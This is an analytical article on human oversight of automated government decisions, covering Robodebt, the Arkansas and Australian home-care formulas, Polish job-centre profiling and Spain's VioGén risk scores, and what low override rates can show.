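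This finding means only that the software calculated correctly from the figures it had. By that standard, the $2,600 debt in the example is also accurate. DHS had so little information because it had stopped asking employers for more. It also had the fortnightly reports the woman made at the time, but instead used an average that it knew might be wrong.

Glenn also rejected the widespread claim that the system had a 20% error rate. About a fifth of the people who received a letter turned out to have no debt after they explained the mismatch, a similar share to that under the old process, and he thought it reasonable for DHS to ask them. He was right that asking someone to explain a mismatch isn't an error. But the 20% figure can't show how many debts were wrong, because anyone who never replied and was given a false debt would be counted as owing money.

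Glenn's report did make many criticisms. He wanted letters to explain averaging, and he wanted DHS to use its legal powers to help people who couldn't get their records. He also suggested testing a large sample of debts. When his office asked whether DHS had modelled how many debts averaging would overstate or understate, DHS said it had not. That answer is hard to reconcile with a December 2014 DHS planning document, described by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%.

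DSS also misled the Ombudsman's office. It supplied new in-house legal advice, which said that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no law or case. When pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion and said that DHS had since changed the scheme to let people correct the figures, although the original plan had already allowed this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the investigation, and classed this as corrupt conduct as well.

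The Royal Commission considered it apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and thought the government should have abandoned it or changed it drastically. DHS improved the scheme that January and February by putting the phone number in its letters, accepting bank statements and sending disputed cases to an officer, but it kept averaging the income of people who didn't respond. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government counted 220,439 reviews before 2017 and more than 900,000 under the programs that followed.

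### The end of the scheme and its cost

People who challenged their debts often won. Beach notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals, rejected averaging as proof of a debt in numerous cases, but the government kept using it. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, while the software still assessed everyone else the same way. The Royal Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its significant first-instance rulings on benefits.

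In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. Albanese recounts in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government cancelled debts based wholly or partly on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected.

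A class action settled in 2021 added about $112 million in compensation. More than half of those compensated got less than $300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The judge who approved the settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation. The Royal Commission then made thousands of internal documents public. Two former recipients sought to use them to reopen the case, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

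Beach approved a new settlement in June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered to claim. Most can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Payments should start before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

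The scheme's total cost depends on what one counts. The New Daily puts it above $2.4 billion. Money magazine lists $971 million across government agencies and a $1.2 billion debt settlement, besides the first round of compensation. But refunding money that DHS should never have collected, or cancelling debts that nobody owed, only reverses a false gain. Excluding those refunds and cancellations, the agencies' costs and the two rounds of compensation come to about $1.6 billion if the government pays the new settlement in full. That is nearly as much as the whole budget package was supposed to save, though any valid debts that the scheme recovered would reduce the figure.

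### Recommendation 17.1

Australian social security law already allowed computers to make decisions. Robodebt was unlawful because an annual average doesn't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, whether a program or an official calculates the average. Requiring human approval of every debt would not have fixed this, because officers in the interim phase also approved averaged debts.

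In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear way to seek a review. It also said that departments should state on their websites that they use automation, explain in plain language how it works, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, said in her statement *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that "nothing has changed" on the request for a legal framework.

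The last of these would probably have helped most. A benefits lawyer who saw the rule "divide annual pay by the number of fortnights" would have spotted the problem quickly, as the DSS officials did in 2014. Recommendation 17.2 asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and ease of use. Neither recommendation would require an official to read a file before a debt notice goes out.

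## Home care set by formula: Arkansas from 2016, Australia from 2025

Robodebt took back money that people had already received, whereas a home care formula can decide how much help a disabled or older person gets in the first place. Arkansas and Australia both kept sending trained assessors to meet these people but stopped letting them override the formula's result.

### The Arkansas formula

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes, to pay aides who help disabled and older people wash, dress, eat and use the toilet at home. A state nurse used to go through a long standard questionnaire with each person, then use her judgment, informed by the answers, to decide how many hours of help they received. In January 2016 the state kept the nurses and the questionnaire but began setting the hours by formula.

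The formula, Resource Utilization Groups or RUGs, came from interRAI, an international network of researchers who design health assessments. It is meant to group people who are likely to need similar amounts of care. The Arkansas version used about 60 of the questionnaire's items to put each person into one of 23 groups, and each group had a fixed number of hours. Two people with nearly identical answers could be put in different groups and get very different amounts of help. A nurse who thought the number of hours was wrong for someone could no longer change it.

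Lecher (2018), in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, published in The Verge, reported that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her home care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The state defended the formula as fairer than the old method, under which the result could depend on which nurse visited.

Legal Aid of Arkansas, a non-profit law firm, sued on behalf of people who had lost hours of care, and the litigation exposed mistakes in the software. The vendor had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes problems. A separate error in the code for cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. These were programming mistakes, separate from any flaws in the formula itself. A nurse assessing someone with cerebral palsy in person was well placed to notice that the result made no sense,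 but by then her opinion no longer affected it.

In November 2017, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the formula on the plaintiffs. The court ruled on procedural grounds. State law required the department to notify the public of a new rule and invite comments, but the department's notice had not explained that a formula would replace the nurses' discretion. The court didn't decide whether the formula was accurate, or whether a person has a right to a nurse's judgment. In 2018 the trial judge struck down the rule, then blocked an emergency rule that the department had issued to keep using the formula.

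The state could therefore adopt another formula as long as it announced it properly, and in 2019 it largely did so. A contractor now assesses people and sorts them into tiers. State nurses then calculate the hours from a schedule that allows a certain number of minutes for each task, such as bathing. The schedule is easier to challenge than RUGs, because a person can point to the time allowed for bathing and say she needs more. But it still limits how many hours the nurse can approve.

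### How Australia's tool turns answers into money

Australia's Support at Home program began on 1 November 2025. It pays for nursing, personal care, cleaning and other help for older people who live at home. It has eight ongoing funding levels, worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. People with lighter needs go to the separate Commonwealth Home Support Programme. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire with an algorithm attached, determines which program and funding level each person gets.

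An assessment goes roughly like this:

1. An assessor talks to the person and enters answers into the tool. This can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. About 24% of assessments happen over the phone.
2. Where relevant, the assessor uses one or more of 11 standard clinical tests, which measure such things as memory, mobility, incontinence and depression.
3. The assessor runs the algorithm. It finds the person ineligible, sends them to the lighter scheme or gives them a Support at Home level. A second algorithm puts them in a priority category for the queue.
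4. The assessor writes a support plan with the person.
5. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to decide, approves the level.

The algorithm works in three layers, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well other help already meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone harder to support than another person with the same abilities and help. Two women who can't shower alone would look the same in the first layer, but the second could separate them if only one has a daughter who comes every morning to help.

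The legal rules set out the first two layers but omit the third layer's regression equations, which give each factor a weight estimated from data. Someone also had to decide how much support a given set of assessment answers should lead to. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* describes experts scoring the level of support a person would need based on those answers.

The same article argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. That can happen, but errors can also cancel out when several tests measure related things. A study comparing the tool's results with the care people turned out to need would show which happens here, and the article reports that no such study exists.

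Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm ignores them, so important facts about a person's life that the coded questions don't cover have no effect on the funding. Officials told a Senate hearing that the notes were still useful for the support plan. The plan can help the person use the money more sensibly, but it can't increase the amount. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that David Pocock, an independent senator, asked how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care or priority.

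### What the 2023 trial was for

Work on Australia's assessment tool started in 2020. In 2021 the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety recommended a single assessment process. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial, with actors playing the older people. Assessors could override the tool at that stage.

A three-month national trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments of real people. It was mainly meant to gather data for refining the classification system. The algorithm wasn't finished at that point, so the trial couldn't show whether the final version put people at the right level.

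The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the trial data. In the review, which the department has released, Taylor Fry considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate in 2024-25 "alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly". It expected testing to inform how far a human decision-maker would keep the final say in future. It called the option of keeping a human in charge of the funding decision an important consideration in its review and a limit on its opinion. The review's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker in the funding decision".

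The reviewers examined only the data, not the modelling, and found some gaps. Assessors had used the two incontinence scales and the depression scale for fewer than 3% of people, probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for taking them. They also rarely used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. These gaps matter most for people with less common problems, because the data used to build a model will contain the least information about them. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run a new classification system for a while before letting it affect funding. It urged the department to validate the data further rather than rely on its opinion alone.

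### When assessors lost the power to override

Officials told the Senate hearing that the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget of May 2024. The department planned to start using the new framework on 1 July 2024. So the government had decided to remove the human check before the tool entered regular use, and before anyone could see how often assessors would disagree with it.

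It is less clear who made the decision, and on what advice. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, said only that it was "made by government". He said the choice to use an algorithm was made in the same budget process, but couldn't say when the government was first briefed on the idea.

The people affected found out much later. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had been told they would be able to apply clinical judgment to the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant on the working group that helped design the tool, said the group had intended it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at Senate estimates, nobody consulted providers or consumer advocates before the override was removed.

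On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department published a new edition of the assessment manual and telephoned the organisations that employ the assessors. The released papers include the script for these calls. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but for ongoing help at home, the outcome "must be accepted by the assessor". The manual gave moving someone from level 3 to level 4 as an example of what was no longer allowed.

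Assessors had lost the authority to override the software, but it still had an override button, which asked them for a reason. The department said it would monitor how assessors used the button and raise any use outside the guidance through "contract management activities", although it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. This meant it might raise an override with the assessor's employer. The assessment organisations had good reason to pay attention, because they share five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*.

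The script also prepared officials to be asked how anyone could know that the algorithm would get it right when the department was "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer cites the data from over 22,000 assessments and says the department would monitor and update the algorithm. Taylor Fry had judged that data for use alongside human decisions, and had not considered whether the human could be removed.

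### A prohibition without the word "override"

The department told assessors that it was following the law. Under the Aged Care Act 2024, a delegate must decide a person's level according to criteria in the rules, and section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each level. The department reads these criteria as so prescriptive that the only ongoing level a delegate can approve is the one the tool produces. The script refers to "clear legal guidance", but the department withheld pages of the same release on the grounds of legal privilege.

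Senator Paul Scarr, who sits on the committee that scrutinises this kind of rule, was surprised to learn that assessors were banned from overruling the tool. He had found the ban in a user guide for their online portal. Scarr (2026) said in *Senate Speech* that section 81-10 does not mention overriding assessments. When the rules came before his committee, nothing suggested that guidelines would impose such a ban.

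Scarr and the department could both be right about the text. A rule that specifies exactly who belongs in level 4 prevents assessors from putting anyone else there, even if it never mentions overriding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, later agreed that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the result. But a senator whose job was to read the rules did not see that they removed the power to override in thousands of assessments a week. In Arkansas, the court stopped the formula because the public notice had failed to explain much the same change.

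The legal rule doesn't explain why the government made the change either. The rules date from 2025, and the government had already decided by then to remove the override. Ministers could have written an exception for cases where the delegate disagreed.

This also makes the tool harder to challenge than Robodebt. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the two. Robodebt's averages contradicted the law on how to calculate a benefit, whereas the law itself defines each home care level by the tool's criteria. A decision can therefore be legally correct even if the person needs far more help than their level pays for.

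### What is left for the assessor to decide

Pocock asked the department what a decision-maker was for if they couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary, replied that the delegate checks that assessors have filled in the tool as they were trained to. She said the assessor's own decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers are "an accurate representation of the individual that I have just assessed".

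That is a check on the inputs. If the assessor recorded that a man can walk unaided when he can't, a delegate who reads the file carefully may notice. But the check doesn't cover a case where every answer is right and the level is still too low.

For months, delegates couldn't easily get even the answers in an assessment corrected, because the tool locked it once the assessor finished. From 29 June 2026, delegates could return an assessment to be amended and see both the old result and the new one. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, calling this a "potential workaround" that let the department avoid admitting a problem. The department had also started showing assessors more about how their answers affect the result.

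These changes leave assessors with only indirect influence over the level. An assessor who thinks it is too low can't override it, but she can look through her answers for one that would raise it if changed. Sometimes she will find a genuine omission. At other times she may be tempted to describe the person as a little worse than they are. An override with a written reason would at least record her disagreement. A changed answer looks like a correction, and it may be used to develop the next version of the algorithm.

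### The case for a binding result

Pugh told the senators that the old system's "high degree of discretion" meant that people with similar clinical needs got vastly different outcomes, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25, about 20% to 25% of the home care packages that assessors approved were at the highest of four levels, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. A gap that wide is hard to explain by need alone, even though places with older or sicker residents should have more people at the top level.

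Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent money that had built up in the old program as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they can't find a worker or are saving for a bad month.

Money is limited, so if one assessor is generous, someone else waits longer. The department argues that standard rules share the money out more fairly. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) covers the dispute at a time when the government was defending the tool as fairer, more consistent and quicker. Delays were also a problem. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to ANAO, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

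These are good arguments for a standard tool, but weaker ones for making its result binding. The department could already record each override with a reason and follow up with organisations that overrode too often. It could have used the same monitoring to find unusually generous assessors without removing their power to override. Its case for the ban must be that assessors would override so often, or so unevenly, that the old differences would return. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25, before the ban took effect, so the department may have the records to show whether this happened. At the hearing, its officials couldn't say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

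The tool can also be consistent and still allocate too little care. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the department designed the algorithm for consistency. But the Inspector-General, an independent official who monitors the aged care system, thinks it also serves to ration access and limit spending. The Inspector-General also argues that flaws in the tool, long waits and high co-payments together push people into hospitals and residential homes sooner than necessary. If so, higher spending on those services offsets part of the saving. The submission judges the program as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the tool.

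### Counting the reviews

A person who disagrees with their level, or a supporter registered to act for them, has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. The call script gave the same answer for cases where the assessor or the delegate disagreed with the level, and neither had a separate way to challenge it.

Aged Care Guide reports that requests for review rose to 989, from 170 the year before. Its figures for how the cases ended differ from those officials gave the Senate, which appear to be earlier.

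| | Senate hearing | Aged Care Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | About 800 | 989 |
| Closed | 181 | 541 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | Not given | 92 |
| Withdrawn | Not given | 215 |
| No legal standing | Not given | 102 |
| Changed, as a share of closed cases | 13% | 24% |
| Changed, as a share of cases affirmed or changed | Not given | 59% |

The 541 is the sum of the four outcomes that the guide lists. Much of the disagreement is over which cases to include in the total. More than half of the closed cases ended without a ruling on the level, because the person withdrew or had no right to a review. Reviewers changed the decision in 132 of the other 224 cases.

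Timing probably explains some of the rest. If the two counts use the same definitions, reviewers closed another 360 cases between the first count and the second, and changed the decision in 108 of them, or 30%. Cases that end with no change are often the simplest to close, so the early figures may have made the tool look better than it was. The definitions may also differ, since "varied or set aside" does not necessarily mean the same as "received a different decision".

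The 59% figure doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good reason, but many with a good reason don't ask, because they are ill, confused about the process or afraid of a fight with the government. The Inspector-General makes this point about complaints in general, which put the burden on the people least able to bear it. Reviews also show almost nothing about how often the tool gives people too much funding, because nobody asks for a review on those grounds.

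The 989 requests equal about half a percent of the number of assessments completed in 2024-25. Such a low share doesn't necessarily mean that almost everyone accepts their level. Similarly, people who never answered the Michigan unemployment agency's fraud questionnaire weren't necessarily admitting fraud.

Even a reviewer's decision doesn't show whether the level of care the tool set met someone's needs. The rule that binds the assessor presumably binds the reviewer too. A reviewer can correct a wrong answer or consider new information, but if the answers are right, they have to affirm a level that both they and the assessor may think is too low. Some of the 92 affirmed decisions could be cases like this. And some changed decisions may reflect an assessor's mistake or an illness that got worse, rather than a fault in the algorithm.

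Other evidence has the same limits. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, collected more than 150 examples of what it said were incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The examples justify an investigation, but they aren't a representative sample, and the group's members earn more when clients get more funding. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) described a man whom the system had rated a low priority before he died, and reported in June that the government had quietly started a rapid review of the algorithm.

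### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. It was initially meant to cover complaints about the tool but not the algorithm itself, a distinction some critics found absurd. The Australian Human Rights Commission still welcomed the investigation in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), and called for human oversight and an accessible review process.

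In a report released on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors couldn't change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public couldn't tell from the available information how answers led to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explaining automated decisions to the public and the other on having a body to audit them.

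The Ombudsman wrote that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official in the department had considered the first of those recommendations in an email and written that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The official meant that the equations were simple enough to follow, but the department had not published them, so outsiders could not check them. On 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report, the department released information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

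The investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or estimate how often they were wrong. In its reply, the department cited the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. So after a trial, a consultant's review and an Ombudsman's investigation, there was still no public measure of how often the tool assigns people the right level.

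The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### Parliament and the January 2027 review route

The Senate had already passed such a bill on 2 July 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced the bill to restore the override, and the Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it. It must also pass the House of Representatives, where the Labor government has a majority.

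As Aged Care Insite describes it, the bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. Overrides could then only raise funding or move someone up the queue. This would protect the people with most to lose, but it would not reduce the overfunding the department complained of, and it would probably raise costs. Allowing changes in both directions would better address the department's complaint but would be less popular with older people.

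In late November a parliamentary committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes a Senate committee's interim report, which called for immediate changes to the law and blamed flawed scoring for delays and early admissions to hospital. The article also makes the sensible point that an override doesn't repair the scoring. An assessor can correct one person's result, but the algorithm will make the same mistake with other people unless somebody studies the overrides and fixes the scoring.

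The government has chosen a smaller change, a review route for exceptional circumstances that it expects to open in January 2027. This could help people whose needs the coded questions miss, depending on how the government defines "exceptional". But unlike an override, a review would come after the decision. People too unwell to ask for a review now may also be too unwell to ask for the new one, unless the assessor can start it for them.

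The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could estimate how often the tool's answer is too low or too high, and for whom, by having experienced clinicians reassess a sample of people without seeing that answer. The department could have done this before November 2025, while its assessors were still allowed to disagree with the tool.

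## Officials who could overrule but seldom did: Poland and Spain

Unlike Australia's home care assessors, who lost the power to change the tool's result, Polish job centre staff kept that power for all five years of a national scoring system but hardly used it. Spanish police can raise a computer's estimate of how much danger a woman is in, but not lower it, and according to published accounts they leave about 95% of the scores unchanged.

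### Three packages of help

Until 2014, Polish job centres chose help for each unemployed person item by item. Most people counted as being in a "special situation", which made them eligible for nearly every form of help, whether or not it was likely to get them a job. The government thought this was inefficient, so a new law divided the help into three packages, called profiles, and required job centres to assign everyone to one straight after registration. The fullest description of the scheme is in the Polish Constitutional Tribunal's judgment on it, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r., sygn. akt K 53/16* (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018).

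| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work soon | Job placement; training, vouchers or start-up money only "in justified cases" | 2% |
| II | People who need some support | Almost everything | 65% |
| III | People far from the job market | A reintegration programme, special programmes, supported jobs; careers advice "in justified cases" | 33% |

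The shares come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). Profile III was meant for people with the greatest difficulties, but job centres had little to offer them. According to Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020), referrals to work placements made up 9.9% of the help that people in profile II received and 0.8% in profile III.

The software assigned each person a profile based on answers to 24 questions. It took eight of the answers, such as age, sex and education, from the registration form. A clerk asked the person the other 16 questions and matched each reply to a fixed list of options. The list for the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options and the clerk had to pick one, so if a man had a bad back, no car and a sick mother, only one of these was recorded.

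Each answer, or combination of answers, added 0 to 8 points to one of two totals, which measured the person's distance from the job market and their readiness to work. Poor education, long unemployment and no independent job search scored among the highest, and high totals led to profile III. The software proposed a profile, which the clerk could accept or change.

The law required the profile to suit the person's needs. But internal ministry papers show that the designers adjusted the formula on pilot data until about 60% of people fell into profile II and 20% into each of the others. In 2015 they changed the target to 70% and 15%. They did not check statistically whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding a job. The shares in the table suggest that they also missed their targets.

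### Fewer than one in a hundred

Jędrzej Niklas co-wrote a study of the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, he reports that clerks changed the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics. Later research put the figure below 4%. The two figures are compatible if clerks began changing results more often or if the counts covered different periods. In both counts, clerks accepted more than 96% of results.

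According to Niklas, clerks seldom changed the profile mostly because they lacked the time to consider each case in detail. They also feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The procedure made both problems worse by requiring clerks to write a detailed justification for the file only when they changed the profile.

The ministry wanted clerks to have the final say, but it also wanted consistent decisions across the country's job centres. A clerk who often overrode the software was using the first policy and undermining the second. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) has since addressed this problem. According to *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, people who oversee such systems should be able to act independently without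 fear of repercussions. Polish clerks were formally allowed to override the software, but some were afraid to do so.

Clerks accepted the results despite their criticisms of the system. Flaszyńska reports that of the 327 job centres that replied to a ministry survey in 2016, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics, and also found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it.

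The survey is weaker evidence of wrong profiles than it looks, though, because many of the complaints were about the packages of help attached to them. 87.8% of the job centres thought the list of help available in each profile was inappropriate. A clerk could agree that a man belonged in profile III and still object that it contained nothing useful for him. Overriding the software would only have moved him to a different package, and clerks could no longer combine items from several packages, as they had done before 2014.

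Some staff seem to have forgotten that they could change the profile, or found it convenient to ignore this. Flaszyńska describes clerks explaining that they couldn't offer something because the assigned profile ruled it out. She points out that they had assigned the profile themselves and could have changed it at any time. She blames training that didn't stress enough that the tool was meant to help staff assess people, not replace their judgment.

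The national figure also hides large differences between job centres. The Constitutional Tribunal cited Panoptykon's data from 35 of them. In some, staff changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while in others they almost never did, or did so only when the unemployed person asked in writing. Job centres with similar numbers of clients differed a lot, so workload can't be the whole explanation. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, sorts the influences into policy, organisation, professional culture and technology. It criticises earlier research for focusing on the mental limits that make people rely too heavily on machines.

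Clerks could also disagree with the computer without recording an override. They chose which listed answer best matched what a person had said, so they could choose one that produced the profile they wanted. According to HIIG, many clerks let the computer decide, some treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and others adjusted it to what the person hoped for. Australian assessors are similarly tempted to fit the answers to the result they want when they reopen a completed questionnaire. Override counts are therefore an unreliable measure of officials' influence.

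### How Poland ended profiling

Poland's Supreme Audit Office examined the scheme as part of a wider review of job centres. In most of those it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, and there were doubts about how to interpret the listed answers. Flaszyńska reports that this could put someone in the wrong profile. A clerk who had misunderstood an answer might not notice anything odd about the resulting profile. AlgorithmWatch adds that the auditors found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in profile III, and so to get less help.

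The Human Rights Commissioner brought the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, objecting that people had no proper way to appeal against a profile. Parliament's representative and the Prosecutor General replied that profiling was a technical step, not a final decision about anybody's rights. The minister said that people could ask for a new profile at any time, or turn the help down. But the law removed unemployed status from anyone who refused to be profiled. That status came with free health insurance, which about 41% of those registering in early 2019 gave as their main reason for signing up.

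In June 2018 the Tribunal unanimously held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal, which Fundacja Panoptykon had called for in its study. The Commissioner won on the narrower point that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify what personal data could be used for profiling. The Tribunal gave the government 12 months to fix this. Parliament could have kept the system by moving the list of data into the law, but it abolished profiling from June 2019.

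Clerks may still use the questionnaire if they find it helpful, but they no longer have to calculate a score, and they can offer anyone any form of help the law provides. The formula behind the two scales didn't change. The software became advisory because Parliament removed the consequences of its score, a rare example of a tool moving in that direction.

In January 2020 Flaszyńska asked every job centre whether it could still identify people far from the job market. All 317 that replied said ending profiling had made no difference, though they had an interest in saying so. One had invented its own letter codes, with A for the old profile I, B and C for II, and D for III, so at least some clerks had found the categories useful.

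### VioGén and the power to raise a score

Spanish police use VioGén, which the interior ministry launched in 2007, to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. After a woman reports violence, an officer completes a questionnaire about the incident, the man's behaviour and her circumstances. The software then assigns the case a risk level, which for most of the system's history was negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

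A woman at negligible risk got the same attention as anybody else who reports a crime. The police keep in touch with a woman at low risk, and at medium risk they also make occasional checks near her home or work. These checks become frequent at high risk, and at extreme risk she gets constant protection. Officers reassess every case periodically, and sooner when the risk is higher.

An officer who thinks the software has underestimated the danger can raise the risk level. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in its 2022 external audit that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the system, so it worked from public information and interviews, including some with women the police had assessed. Its audit is better evidence of how people experience VioGén than of how well the formula predicts violence.

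The interior ministry defends VioGén on the grounds that it helps the police direct limited protection to the women in most danger, and that officers are free to raise the score. In 2024 the ministry told The New York Times that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since the system began. That is a large improvement, but Spain also expanded its specialist courts and strengthened other protections in those years, and the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to VioGén. The newspaper also reported that about 8% of women scored at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, had reported further harm. These aren't error rates, since a low score doesn't rule out further harm, but 8% is high for a category called negligible.

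In 2025 the ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which dropped the negligible level. A woman with an open case now starts at low risk or above without an officer having to raise her score.

Letting officers raise a score but not lower it makes sense if underestimating the danger is the worse mistake. But an officer who thought a score was too high had no way to record that, so the 95% of scores left unchanged include any such cases along with those where the officer agreed. Raising a score also commits colleagues to more patrols, which gives a busy police station a reason not to do it.

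### What a low override rate can prove

Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, or 50, and officials override it in 1% of cases, or 10. The final number of errors could be anywhere from 40, if every override corrects an error, to 60, if every override replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If the tool were wrong in only 1% of cases, the same 10 overrides could correct every error, and the low override rate would not be a problem.

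| Tool wrong in | Errors before review | Overrides | Errors left, at best | Errors left, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 1% of cases | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

So an override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors officials can have corrected by overriding. The largest share of errors they can have corrected is the override rate divided by the error rate, which in the first row is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. It is hard to judge from this limit whether the officials did their job without knowing the error rate. A higher override rate isn't necessarily better, because officials can replace good results with bad ones.

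No error rate is available for Poland, and it is hard to say what would count as an error. The designers had tuned the formula to produce certain proportions of each profile, and nobody had established which profile each person should have had. The low override rate therefore doesn't prove that clerks approved wrong profiles. The main reasons to suspect they did are that clerks reported having no time and fearing their supervisors, and that override rates differed between similar job centres. If clerks in one office often changed profiles and clerks in a similar office almost never did, the software's accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference.

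An average override rate can hide differences between offices. If ten offices handle 100 cases each, and one changes 10 results while the others change none, the overall rate is 1%. The clerks in the office that made changes may be checking carefully, or they may be bending the rules for people they like. The clerks in the other nine have made no visible difference to the results.

The most useful extra evidence would be a blind review. An agency could pick 200 of the 1,000 cases at random and have two experienced officials decide each one separately, without seeing the software's answer. Two are needed because officials also disagree with each other. If both reviewers disagreed with the software in 10 of the 200 cases, but the original officials overrode it in only two, then the original officials accepted at least eight doubtful results. If the reviewers disagreed with the software only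 in the same two cases that the original officials overrode, the original officials' agreement with it in the rest would look justified.

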